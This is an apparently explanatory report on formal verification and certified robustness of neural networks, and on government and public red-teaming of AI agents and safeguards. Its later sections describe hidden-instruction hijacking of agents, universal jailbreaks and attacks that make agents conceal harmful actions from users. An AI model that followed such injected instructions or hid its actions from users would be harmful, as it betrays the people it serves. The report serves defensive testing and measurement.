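Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but this usually lowers its accuracy. One benchmark uses six image classifiers trained this way. One of them classified 83.5% of unaltered test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that its answer would stay the same for 66.0% if each colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. A network of the same design, tested with changes of up to 8 steps, classified 57.2% correctly, and its answer could be proved stable for 35.5%. Even with 1,000 seconds per picture, 5% of all attempts on the six networks ended without a result.

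### Transformers and text

*Transformers*, the design behind today's large language models, are much harder to verify. The two in the ViT benchmark have two and three layers and about 70,000 parameters. Their designers made them unusually small and replaced one standard component with a simpler one so that tools might be able to verify them. The networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly, and each property allows every colour value to change by only one step out of 255. The instances are harder than average because the designers removed pictures that a simple method could already verify. Still, α,β-CROWN solved no more of them in 2026 than in 2025. A separate benchmark of image generators includes another transformer, but only five input numbers vary in that test.

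Part of the difficulty comes from a step called attention. A ReLU network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, whereas attention computes some of its weights from the input and then multiplies them by other values that also depend on the input. A verifier must therefore bound products of two uncertain quantities. Suppose *a* and *b* can each lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Their product *ab* also lies in that range, but if *a* and *b* are always equal, it is never negative. A verifier that doesn't track this relationship must allow for negative values that cannot occur, and this happens many times in every layer.

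The competition has one benchmark on text, safeNLP. A separate model, Sentence-BERT, first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the network being verified sorts lists of 30 numbers into two classes. This network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons and is not a language model. In one dataset it must recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, and in the other it deals with medical questions.

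To write a specification, the designers take a sentence and produce variants with the same meaning, for example by changing letters or words, or asking a language model to rephrase it. They convert the variants into numbers and find the smallest box that contains them. The network meets the specification if it puts every point in the box in the same class. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662.

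Neither a proof nor a counterexample translates directly into a statement about sentences. The proof applies only inside the box, and a new paraphrase may fall outside it. A counterexample may be a list of numbers that no sentence produces. Sentence-BERT, a far larger network than the classifier, remains unverified.

A large language model can have a million times as many parameters as the transformers in the ViT benchmark. It also writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. Errors in a verifier's bounds can accumulate as this repeats, much as they did from second to second in a simulated flight. NeuralSAT's developers have begun work on representing sets of values inside large GPT models, but the 2026 competition included no model that writes text.

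### What would one prove about a chatbot?

A faster verifier would still need a specification. For the aircraft, engineers could write Property 3 as a few inequalities about distance, angle and speed. The image benchmarks take their specifications from human labels. If a person labeled a picture "cat", the network must still classify it as a cat when the picture changes slightly. Nobody has written a comparable formal specification of harmful text.

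It is hard to write an accurate formal specification for the rule that a chatbot must not help anyone make a poison. A list of forbidden words would be precise, but it would block a toxicology textbook and miss instructions that use other words. Whether an answer helps a poisoner also depends on what the person already knows and what other answers they have collected. A developer could instead train a second network to recognise harmful text, and define harm as whatever that network flags. This specification would be formal, but it would include all of the second network's mistakes. If an attacker got the chatbot to produce harmful text that the second network did not flag, a proof that the chatbot meets the specification would still be valid.

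Precise rules are easier to write for the software around a model than for the model itself. If an AI agent makes payments through an ordinary program, engineers can prove, without knowing anything about the model's weights, that the program rejects any transfer above 100 euros. The proof does not show whether a 90-euro payment is sensible, or prevent the agent from making it many times.

### When a verifier is wrong

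Verifiers are programs and can have bugs, so two benchmarks test the verifiers themselves. One, SAT ReLU, consists of 100 logic puzzles turned into small networks by the same kind of construction that Katz and colleagues used to show that verification is NP-complete. Half of the puzzles have a solution, and the designers know which. Three tools answered all of them correctly in 2025, and four did in 2026. SobolBox made 33 mistakes in 2025. It samples inputs and searches near the most extreme outputs, and its developer describes its "proofs" as unsound.

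SoundnessBench is more demanding because its designers hide counterexamples where standard attacks are unlikely to find them. In 2025, all 50 of its properties were false, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample to every one. NeuralSAT and CORA, established verification tools that placed second and fourth overall, reported incorrect proofs for 12 and 18 of the properties, respectively.

Whether the tools lost points for this depended on a numerical tolerance. Kaulen and colleagues published two rankings. The main one, shown above, allowed no discrepancy when the organisers reran a counterexample to check that it broke the property. The alternative allowed a discrepancy of one millionth. On SoundnessBench, NeuralSAT earned 420 points in the main ranking and lost 1,500 in the alternative. CORA went from 180 points to minus 2,700.

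Under the exact rule, NNV received credit for 190 proofs on the 200 CIFAR-100 instances and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples, so at least 19 properties counted as both true and false. With the small tolerance, NNV received 19 penalties, and the number of wrong answers across the main benchmarks, excluding SobolBox, rose from 7 to 58.

### Rounding

These disputes arise because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits, and a network must add 1, 0.004 and 0.004. Adding from left to right gives 1.004, which the machine rounds to 1.00, and adding the last number gives 1.00 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and then 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. A property that requires the output to stay below 1.005 therefore holds for the first order and fails for the second. Real computers keep more digits, but a large network performs millions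 of additions, and different processors may do them in different orders.

A tolerance does not solve the problem, because it changes the property being checked. A verifier may correctly prove that an output never exceeds 1, while another tool finds an input whose output is exactly 1. With a tolerance, that input counts as a violation, although both tools are right. This could explain the two penalties PyRAT received in the alternative 2025 ranking.

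The organisers changed the rule for 2026 so that a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the permitted set, and they compute the output with one fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the property exactly, any tool that reported a proof loses points. If it breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample gets full points but no other tool loses any. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the fixed software also rounds numbers.

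The new check probably explains many of the wrong answers in 2026. NeuralSAT had no penalties on safeNLP in 2025 and 86 in 2026, although the organisers list the same version of the tool in both years. NeuralSAT may well have correctly reported that those properties fail but given counterexamples slightly outside the permitted set of inputs. A late bug that corrupted Agate's counterexamples caused most of its 955 errors. The organisers count faulty counterexamples and false proofs together, so the totals in the ranking do not show how often a tool claimed to have proved a property that is false.

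ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances in 2026, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed almost every picture for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose tools that report false proofs. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Until someone checks its proofs independently, α,β-CROWN's 123 is the safer figure for how many instances can be proved.

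The same rounding can make the network on a product's chip behave differently from the network in the proof, because many verification methods assume exact real numbers. PyRAT's developers say that their tool accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they do not say this about graphics processors, which the fastest methods need. Engineers can guard against rounding errors by proving a stronger property, for example that the score for "stop" exceeds every other score by more than the largest possible rounding error. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require proofs that a separate program can check.

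### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending this approach from single networks to powerful AI systems as a whole. The proposal combines a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate. The certificate could be an absolute proof or a bound on the probability of harm.

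The search for near collisions had the same structure on a small scale. The equations of motion served as the model of the world, the 500-foot limit as the specification, and the backward search as the verifier. The search also illustrates the main objection, because any certificate would have depended on Bak and Tran's simplifying assumptions about the sensors and the intruder. For an AI system that advises on biology or runs a company's computers, the model would have to cover people, institutions and other software, including people trying to defeat the system. If the model leaves out a route to harm, the system can still be dangerous even when the certificate is mathematically correct.

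Supporters can reply that a developer need not model everything. A controller for a power grid or a factory has a limited set of actions, and engineers already have good equations for much of what it affects. The power-grid benchmark gives this reply some support. Its networks predict settings for the grid, and the property to be verified limits how far those settings may violate the laws of electricity and the capacity of the lines. These networks have 4,000 to 680,000 parameters, few enough for current tools to handle. General-purpose assistants are much harder to verify because their networks are not tractable and there is no agreed specification for them.

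## Statistical certificates for an image classifier

Many image classifiers are too large for the verifiers in the previous section. With *randomized smoothing*, an engineer runs the classifier many times on noisy copies of a picture, takes a vote, and calculates from the vote how far an attacker would have to alter the picture to change the outcome. This doesn't require analysing the network. Earlier researchers had proposed the idea with looser guarantees. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the version that is now standard.

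Like the 3/*n* bound, the result comes from random sampling and holds with a stated confidence. But here the defender draws the random noise, so the guarantee holds even when an attacker chooses the picture.

### From a vote to a radius

Suppose the car maker wants a certificate for one photograph of a stop sign, with each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make noisy copies by adding to every colour value a random number from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation *σ*. Each copy gets fresh noise.
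2. Run the network on 100 copies and note the most common answer, say "stop".
3. Run it on 100,000 new copies and count how often "stop" comes up. From the count, calculate a lower bound *p* on the true probability of "stop" under this noise. With 99,100 votes for "stop", *p* is 0.99 at 99.9% confidence.
4. If *p* is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise, report "stop" with the *certified radius*

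*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so a fraction *p* of the bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(*p*) standard deviations above the mean. For *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 2.33, so with *σ* = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. The formula assumes the worst case, in which a single runner-up receives all of the remaining probability, 1 − *p*.

The radius is a distance between pictures, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values. Cohen and colleagues explain that, within a distance of 1.0, an attacker could change one value by the full 255 steps, 100 values by 25 steps each, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. The car maker's specification allowed every value to change by one step. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, changing them all by one step gives a distance of 1.52, so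 a radius of 1.16 would not quite cover it.

The certificate applies to what Cohen and colleagues call the smoothed classifier, which is the original network combined with the noise and the voting. If the car maker installs the original network alone, the guarantee does not hold.

### Why the answer cannot change

The noisy copies of a picture form a cloud around it. If an attacker moves the picture by a distance *d*, the cloud moves with it. When *d* is small compared with *σ*, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the mix of answers the network gives cannot differ much between them.

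Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case. It is a network whose wrong answers all lie on the side towards which the attacker pushes, behind a flat boundary. For that network, the probability of "stop" falls from *p* to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/*σ*)

With *p* = 0.99, *σ* = 0.5 and *d* = 1, this is Φ(0.33), or about 63%, so "stop" still wins the vote. This probability falls to 50% when *d* reaches *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*), which is the certified radius. Every other network with the same *p* does at least as well. The researchers also proved that a larger radius cannot be certified from these vote probabilities alone. The argument does not depend on the network's size or design.

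### Confidence and cost

The 99.9% confidence refers to the random sampling of noise. For any picture, there is at most a 0.1% chance that the sampled noise skews the count enough that the procedure reports too large a radius. This does not mean that 0.1% of attacks succeed, because if the certificate is correct, no change within the radius can alter the vote's true winner.

*LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on deterministic guarantees, argues that even this small error rate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that lowering it takes many more samples. The increase is modest in the most favourable case, a unanimous vote. The chance of a wrong answer is then below 6.9/*n*, which is the 3/*n* rule adjusted to 99.9% confidence. For an error rate of one in a million, the 6.9 becomes 13.8, so twice as many samples give the same radius, but absolute certainty still requires a different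 method.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if the classifier labels all 100,000 copies "stop", *p* is only 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8 × *σ*. At *σ* = 0.5, no picture can have a certified radius above 1.9.

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph, which is too slow for a car approaching a junction. A vote with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds but abstained on 12% of pictures. An attacker who stays just inside the radius may also be able to force abstentions by making the vote nearly a tie. For the car maker, no answer at a stop sign may be as bad as a wrong one.

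*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by running the network once and drawing the votes from a mathematical approximation of how it responds to noise. This was up to 494 times faster on small devices. However, because the votes come from the approximation, the certificate is only as good as the approximation's fit to the real network, and the method's scores are not comparable with those of ordinary smoothing.

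### Results on ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The usual measure is *certified accuracy* at a given radius, the share of test pictures that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large. Cohen and colleagues tested 500 ImageNet pictures. At the time, no other certified defence had been shown to work on ImageNet.

Many later methods use a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to remove the noise from the picture before an ordinary classifier labels it. The guarantee still applies because the theorem treats the two models as one network. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) noticed that the cleaned pictures differ from real photographs, so they trained the classifier on the cleaned pictures it classified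 worst. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) trained a single network to do both jobs in one pass.

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 (500 pictures) | Lei and colleagues, 2025 (500 pictures) | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 (100 pictures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 64.0% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 51.2% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 40.0% | 56% |
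| 2.0 | 19% | 32.6% | 40% |
| 2.5 | 15% | 25.0% | 38% |
| 3.0 | 12% | – | 29% |

Each figure uses the best noise level for that radius, so no single classifier achieves all the figures in a column. The last column is also the least certain, because with 100 pictures a score of 56% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The teams also used different classifiers, and an older cleaning method that both ran for comparison scored 54% at radius 1.0 in Hedayatnia and colleagues' test but 41.4% in Lei and colleagues'. Still, certified accuracy has clearly risen a lot since 2019, most of all at large radii.

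Computing times vary just as widely. The network in the table took Lei and colleagues 1 minute 41 seconds per picture with 100,000 copies. A smaller network took 6 seconds with 10,000 copies and reached 45.2% at radius 1.0. One competing method needed 52 minutes.

### More noise, less accuracy

A larger *σ* increases the radius but hides more of the picture. In the original experiments, ordinary accuracy fell from 67% at *σ* = 0.25 to 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. Better networks still lose accuracy to the noise. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that BEiT, a large classifier, gets 88.6% of ImageNet's validation pictures right without noise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports 74.4% for a smoothed BEiT classifier at *σ* = 0.5 and 56.0% at *σ* = 1.0.

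Sun and colleagues tried to reduce the trade-off by choosing the noise level separately for each picture. Because an attacker could try to manipulate that choice, they used a second smoothed network to make it and certified that it stays the same for nearby pictures. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii. On ImageNet, the best version covered radii 1.0 and 2.0 with one system, but scored lower at each than a network with a fixed *σ*. It scored 48.0% at radius 1.0, where a fixed *σ* of 0.5 gave 52.4%, and 17.0% at radius 2.0, where a fixed *σ* of 1.0 gave 24.0%.

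Smoothing may reduce accuracy more for some classes than for others. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) cites a finding that smoothing causes this disparity by shrinking the regions a classifier assigns to its classes. The car maker should therefore check accuracy on stop signs as well as average accuracy.

### Stickers and rotated signs

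*Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet imply security, describes the guarantee as one against additive changes, which are numbers added to the pixel values. A sticker or a rotation can also be written that way, but the distances are large compared with those in the table above, which stops at 3. A black sticker covering 20 by 20 pixels of pure red changes 400 colour values by the full range, a distance of 20. Turning the sign slightly moves the edges of its white letters. If 100 pixels go from white to red, two colour values change in each, and the distance is 14.

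Researchers have built versions of smoothing that certify robustness to rotations and shifts, but the engineer must specify the transformation in advance. In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the likely changes from data. For each picture, they find the 500 most similar ones in a dataset and shape the noise to match the differences among them. On 100 portraits, a network that detects smiles reached a certified accuracy of 92% at *σ* = 0.5, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing.

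These two percentages refer to different guarantees. The new certificate covers only changes that combine at most 500 directions of variation, while a picture of 224 by 224 pixels can vary in 150,528 directions. Changing a single pixel almost always produces a picture outside the certified set. The certificate may suit a hospital concerned about natural variation, such as a lesion that is slightly larger in one X-ray than in another, but it offers little protection against an attacker.

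The 45% also needs careful interpretation, because it did not change when the noise doubled, which suggests that the network was giving nearly every portrait the same answer. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) warns that a classifier that always gives the same answer is certified at every radius for all the pictures where that answer is right. If 90% of the car maker's test photographs showed stop signs, a program that always output "stop" would have a certified accuracy of 90%. The paper therefore recommends always reading certified accuracy alongside ordinary accuracy.

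### Certificates for language models

Random numbers can't be added to words the way they can to pixel values, so *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) proposes removing random parts of the prompt instead, while keeping the fixed template around the user's text intact.

Such a certificate could, for example, cover a harmful request of 100 words. The defender makes many copies that each keep ten random words, and the system refuses the request if the model refuses most of the copies. If an attacker replaces three words, about 73% of the copies contain none of the replacements. Even if the model complies with all the other copies, the system still refuses as long as the model refused at least 78% of the copies of the original request. This worst-case guarantee holds whatever the three new words are. But the model has to recognise a harmful request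 from a tenth of its words, and the guarantee does not cover extensive rewording, because if the attacker replaces 40 words, 99.6% of the copies contain at least one replacement.

SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, changes random characters in several copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out its certificate for an attack that adds a string of characters to a harmful request. If each altered copy defeats the attack with probability *α*, the chance that at least half of *N* copies do so is

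Σ (*N* choose *t*) × *α*ᵗ × (1 − *α*)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from *t* = *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*

With 11 copies, the defence succeeds 98.8% of the time if *α* = 0.8, but only 25% of the time if *α* = 0.4, which is worse than using a single copy. The success rate therefore depends heavily on *α*, which SmoothLLM calculates by assuming that the attack's added string stops working once *k* or more of its characters change.

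*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this assumption rarely holds. In tests with two known attack methods, success rates declined gradually as more characters changed and did not drop to zero. The paper instead assumes that an attack has at most a small probability *ε* of working after *k* changes, and it estimates the decline from observed attacks. This weaker assumption makes the certificate more believable, but the certificate covers only attacks that behave like the ones in the data. Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers every change within the radius, so it needs no such data.

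Reworded requests are the hardest case for SmoothLLM because they may contain no fragile string, and a person or a model can usually still read a sentence with a few wrong letters. The formula also assumes a function that decides whether a response counts as a jailbreak, which raises the problem of specifying harmful text again. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) extends the theoretical analysis to smoothing defences in general and presents one that needs only black-box access, so developers could use it with closed models.

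## Government testers look for flaws in AI agents and safeguards

Nobody can yet prove much about the large language models that people use as assistants, so government testers attack them and record what works. Much of the published work comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both test models under voluntary agreements with the developers. They examine whether an outsider can hijack an agent, and whether a user can get past a model's safeguards and obtain help with, for example, a biological weapon.

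### CAISI's hijacking tests

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, describes tests of agents running on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. The framework simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging service Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the agent works on a legitimate task for its user and encounters data in which the tester has hidden instructions for a different task. The hijacking counts as a success if the agent completes that second task.

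Before relying on the framework, CAISI staff spent several days fixing bugs and adding attacker tasks with more serious consequences, such as running an untrusted program on the user's computer or sending all of the user's cloud files to a stranger. The agent often carried out these tasks too.

In AgentDojo's results, the updated Sonnet was among the most resistant models, and the strongest existing attack worked only 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then designed new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and measured them on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about where the agent is used.

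The rise from 11% to 81% came entirely from the testers' work, since the model was the same in both measurements. A developer who had tried only the existing attacks could truthfully have reported 11%, and a buyer would have badly misjudged the agent. Many defences against adversarial examples once looked strong because they too had been tested only against existing attacks.

### What one success rate leaves out

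CAISI looked more closely at five of the attacker's tasks. The mildest was sending a harmless email to a stranger. The most elaborate was copying the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but success rates and damage varied widely between tasks. Running a malicious program worried CAISI most, because it often succeeded and could enable further attacks. Stealing the files succeeded much less often, but CAISI argued that developers should still guard against it because the harm would be so large.

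The 57% also came from a single attempt at each attack. A language model can respond differently to the same input each time, so an attacker who fails may simply try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A clean test run is therefore less reassuring than it looks. By the 3/*n* rule, the failure rate could still be about 3% after a hundred tests without a failure, and at that rate an attacker with a hundred attempts would succeed 95% of the time.

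When CAISI tried each of the five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. For a *p* of 57%, the formula would have predicted practically 100%, which is too high because the tasks are not equally hard. An average of 80% could arise, for example, if four of the attacks succeeded at least once and the fifth never did. Repetition helps an attacker a great deal, but only on tasks where the attack sometimes works. Testers therefore have to repeat the attacks on each task to measure the risk from repetition, because they cannot calculate it from the average success rate.

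### Two public competitions

Public competitions can bring in far more attackers than a government team has. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a competition on its website in which people attacked AI agents for prizes. UK AISI co-sponsored the event with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others, and coordinated the judging with the US AI Safety Institute (later renamed CAISI). AI systems judged each submission first, and human experts ruled on appeals that needed a closer look.

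*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of tests that gave AI agents simulated tools and explicit rules. Participants tried to make the agents break a rule, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records, and eventually succeeded against every model on every kind of forbidden behaviour. Instructions hidden in outside material worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for instructions typed directly into the chat.

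Gray Swan held a second competition in late 2025, limited to hijacking agents through outside material. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed the competition with researchers from CAISI, UK AISI and several developers. In most scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent perform a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final message to the user.

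| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The models, the tasks and the definition of success all changed, so the similar rates per attempt do not show that security stayed the same. Even within one competition, the rate depends on how it is calculated. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an average of 12.7% for the spring event, well above the 3.4% rate per attempt, apparently because it divides successes by user sessions, which can each include several attempts.

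In the second competition, attackers' success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that hijacking remains a problem for every leading model, but that the models differ so sharply that customers should compare them before choosing one. A model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it resists hijacking. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 score about the same on a test of scientific knowledge, yet attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

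At the low success rate of 0.5% per attempt against Opus 4.5, the formula gives an attacker a 39% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. But all of the successes came in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and no attempt succeeded in the other 24. If the scenarios had been equally hard and the roughly 12,000 attempts on Opus had been spread evenly across them, only about seven would have remained unbroken. An operator may therefore be much safer than the average suggests if its use resembles one of the 24 unbroken scenarios, but is in more danger if it resembles one of the other 13.

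The concealment rule also lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the concealment test in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5%. Opus met the test in 24% of the cases where it performed the action, which implies that it did so in about 2% of attempts, four times its published rate. These higher figures are more relevant to a company that worries more about a stolen file than a misleading message.

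Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, because participants could read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers rarely know so much. But the rates also depend on the participants' skill, and a few skilled participants contributed a disproportionate share of the successes, so a better attacker could exceed the bound. The number of successes also kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. The rates are also harder to interpret because the organisers switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models to compare them fairly with models that lack it. In a later test, Kimi K2 resisted attacks slightly better with reasoning on.

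### Old attacks and new models

Competitions produce thousands of successful attacks, which developers can easily run against any new model. After the spring competition, the organisers tried 4,700 selected attacks on 19 models, including some that had not taken part. A single query made the models misbehave in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. With ten queries per scenario, the figure approached 100% for most models. Because the selection had already removed failed attacks, these rates are a reasonable indication of the risk from an attacker who collects attacks that others have found, but a poor guide to the risk from one who starts from nothing.

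The choice of attacks can also make a model look safer than it is. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the second competition on every model. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus. Because most of the attacks had come from tests of weaker models, only 2.5% of the full set succeeded on Opus. A test set like this can separate weak models from strong ones, but it contains few attacks that would work on the strongest.

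Gray Swan has therefore kept repeating the competition with new scenarios and models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from a developer with a model in a related contest, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August.

### Access, flaws and fixes

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two agencies. The agencies' statements are much shorter. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave it in-depth access, including tools and details of safeguards that are not public. CAISI (2025) credits its research with concrete security improvements and refers readers to the companies' posts for the details. Public information about the flaws, and about how well the companies repaired them, therefore comes mainly from the companies.

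In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the testers used early access to learn how the system was built and then attacked the released version. They found two previously unknown security flaws, which at first seemed useless because other protections blocked them. CAISI got past those protections about half the time by combining the flaws with a hijacking attack. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where they were logged in.

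OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report, but it describes no later test by CAISI of whether the fix could be circumvented. The case also shows a weakness in testing the software and the model separately. A conventional security review might have dismissed the two holes as harmless, and a test of hijacking alone would not have found them. CAISI also used ChatGPT Agent to help look for flaws in the agent itself, so the two meanings of "testing for vulnerabilities" overlapped in this case.

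UK AISI worked with OpenAI from May 2025 on the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some restrictions removed, and its internal policies on biological misuse. UK AISI's testers could read the reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for harmful requests, and OpenAI turned off individual protections so the testers could examine the others in isolation. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again.

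The testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some concerned the product's configuration, which let harmful material pass in or out without triggering the moderation system. Others concerned the monitors, which OpenAI retrained and measured against the jailbreaks UK AISI had found. By the end, UK AISI considered the full system substantially stronger. Its testers could still defeat the safeguards, but only with sophisticated techniques, and they set off many warnings while developing them. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the test, but an ordinary user who set off that many warnings would probably lose access before developing a successful attack.

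Both agencies also tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, programs that check a model's inputs and outputs for harmful content. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the agencies received models with levels of protection ranging from none to full, documents on the safeguards' design and known weaknesses, and the classifiers' live scores. The testers found ways to mislead the classifiers and to disguise harmful content from them. They also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective one. Anthropic patched some flaws individually, but it restructured its safeguards to address one jailbreak because a patch would have left similar attacks open. Anthropic does not say how long these repairs took.

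With this deep access to internal documents and live scores, testers have so far kept finding flaws that an outsider might have needed far longer to find, or might never have found. If they searched for weeks and found nothing, that would be much better evidence of security than a failed attack by someone who sees only the model's answers.

### How long a safeguard lasts

UK AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts need to find a *universal jailbreak*, an attack that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. In tests of safeguards against biological misuse, the experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier system and over seven hours for the later one.

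The 40-fold rise comes from only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a UK AISI researcher, Davies (2025) reports that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A developer that adds a special monitor for biology may leave everything else much less protected. UK AISI also found that simple, widely known jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems.

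| System | Type of misuse | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two systems, released 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Later of the two systems | Biological | over 7 hours |
| One model in Davies's talk | Biological | about 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful requests | 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |

In spring 2026, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The news site The Decoder reports that UK AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a jailbreak for cyberattacks. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including tasks that an agent carried out in several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking whether the final version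 worked, so the public has no independent evidence that it does.

Expert hours are an awkward measure. The 10-minute test used a vulnerability that was already public, while the seven-hour test required a new attack, so the difference in time partly reflects whether someone else had already done the work. If the new attack became public and the developer did not block it, the next person might need only minutes. Automation could also make the measure obsolete by replacing human hours with computing time. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

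Developers use automation as well. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) of graphics-processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The company says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, changes the safeguards and tests again.

### The newest results

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the safety document released with the model in September 2026, shows how much the choice of measure matters. In OpenAI's internal test of indirect hijacking, 0.21% of individual attacks succeeded against Astra, compared with 3.77% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, an 18-fold improvement. Gray Swan's outside test used 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions and counted whether at least one of 15 attempts per scenario succeeded. By this measure, the average failure rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, about a threefold improvement.

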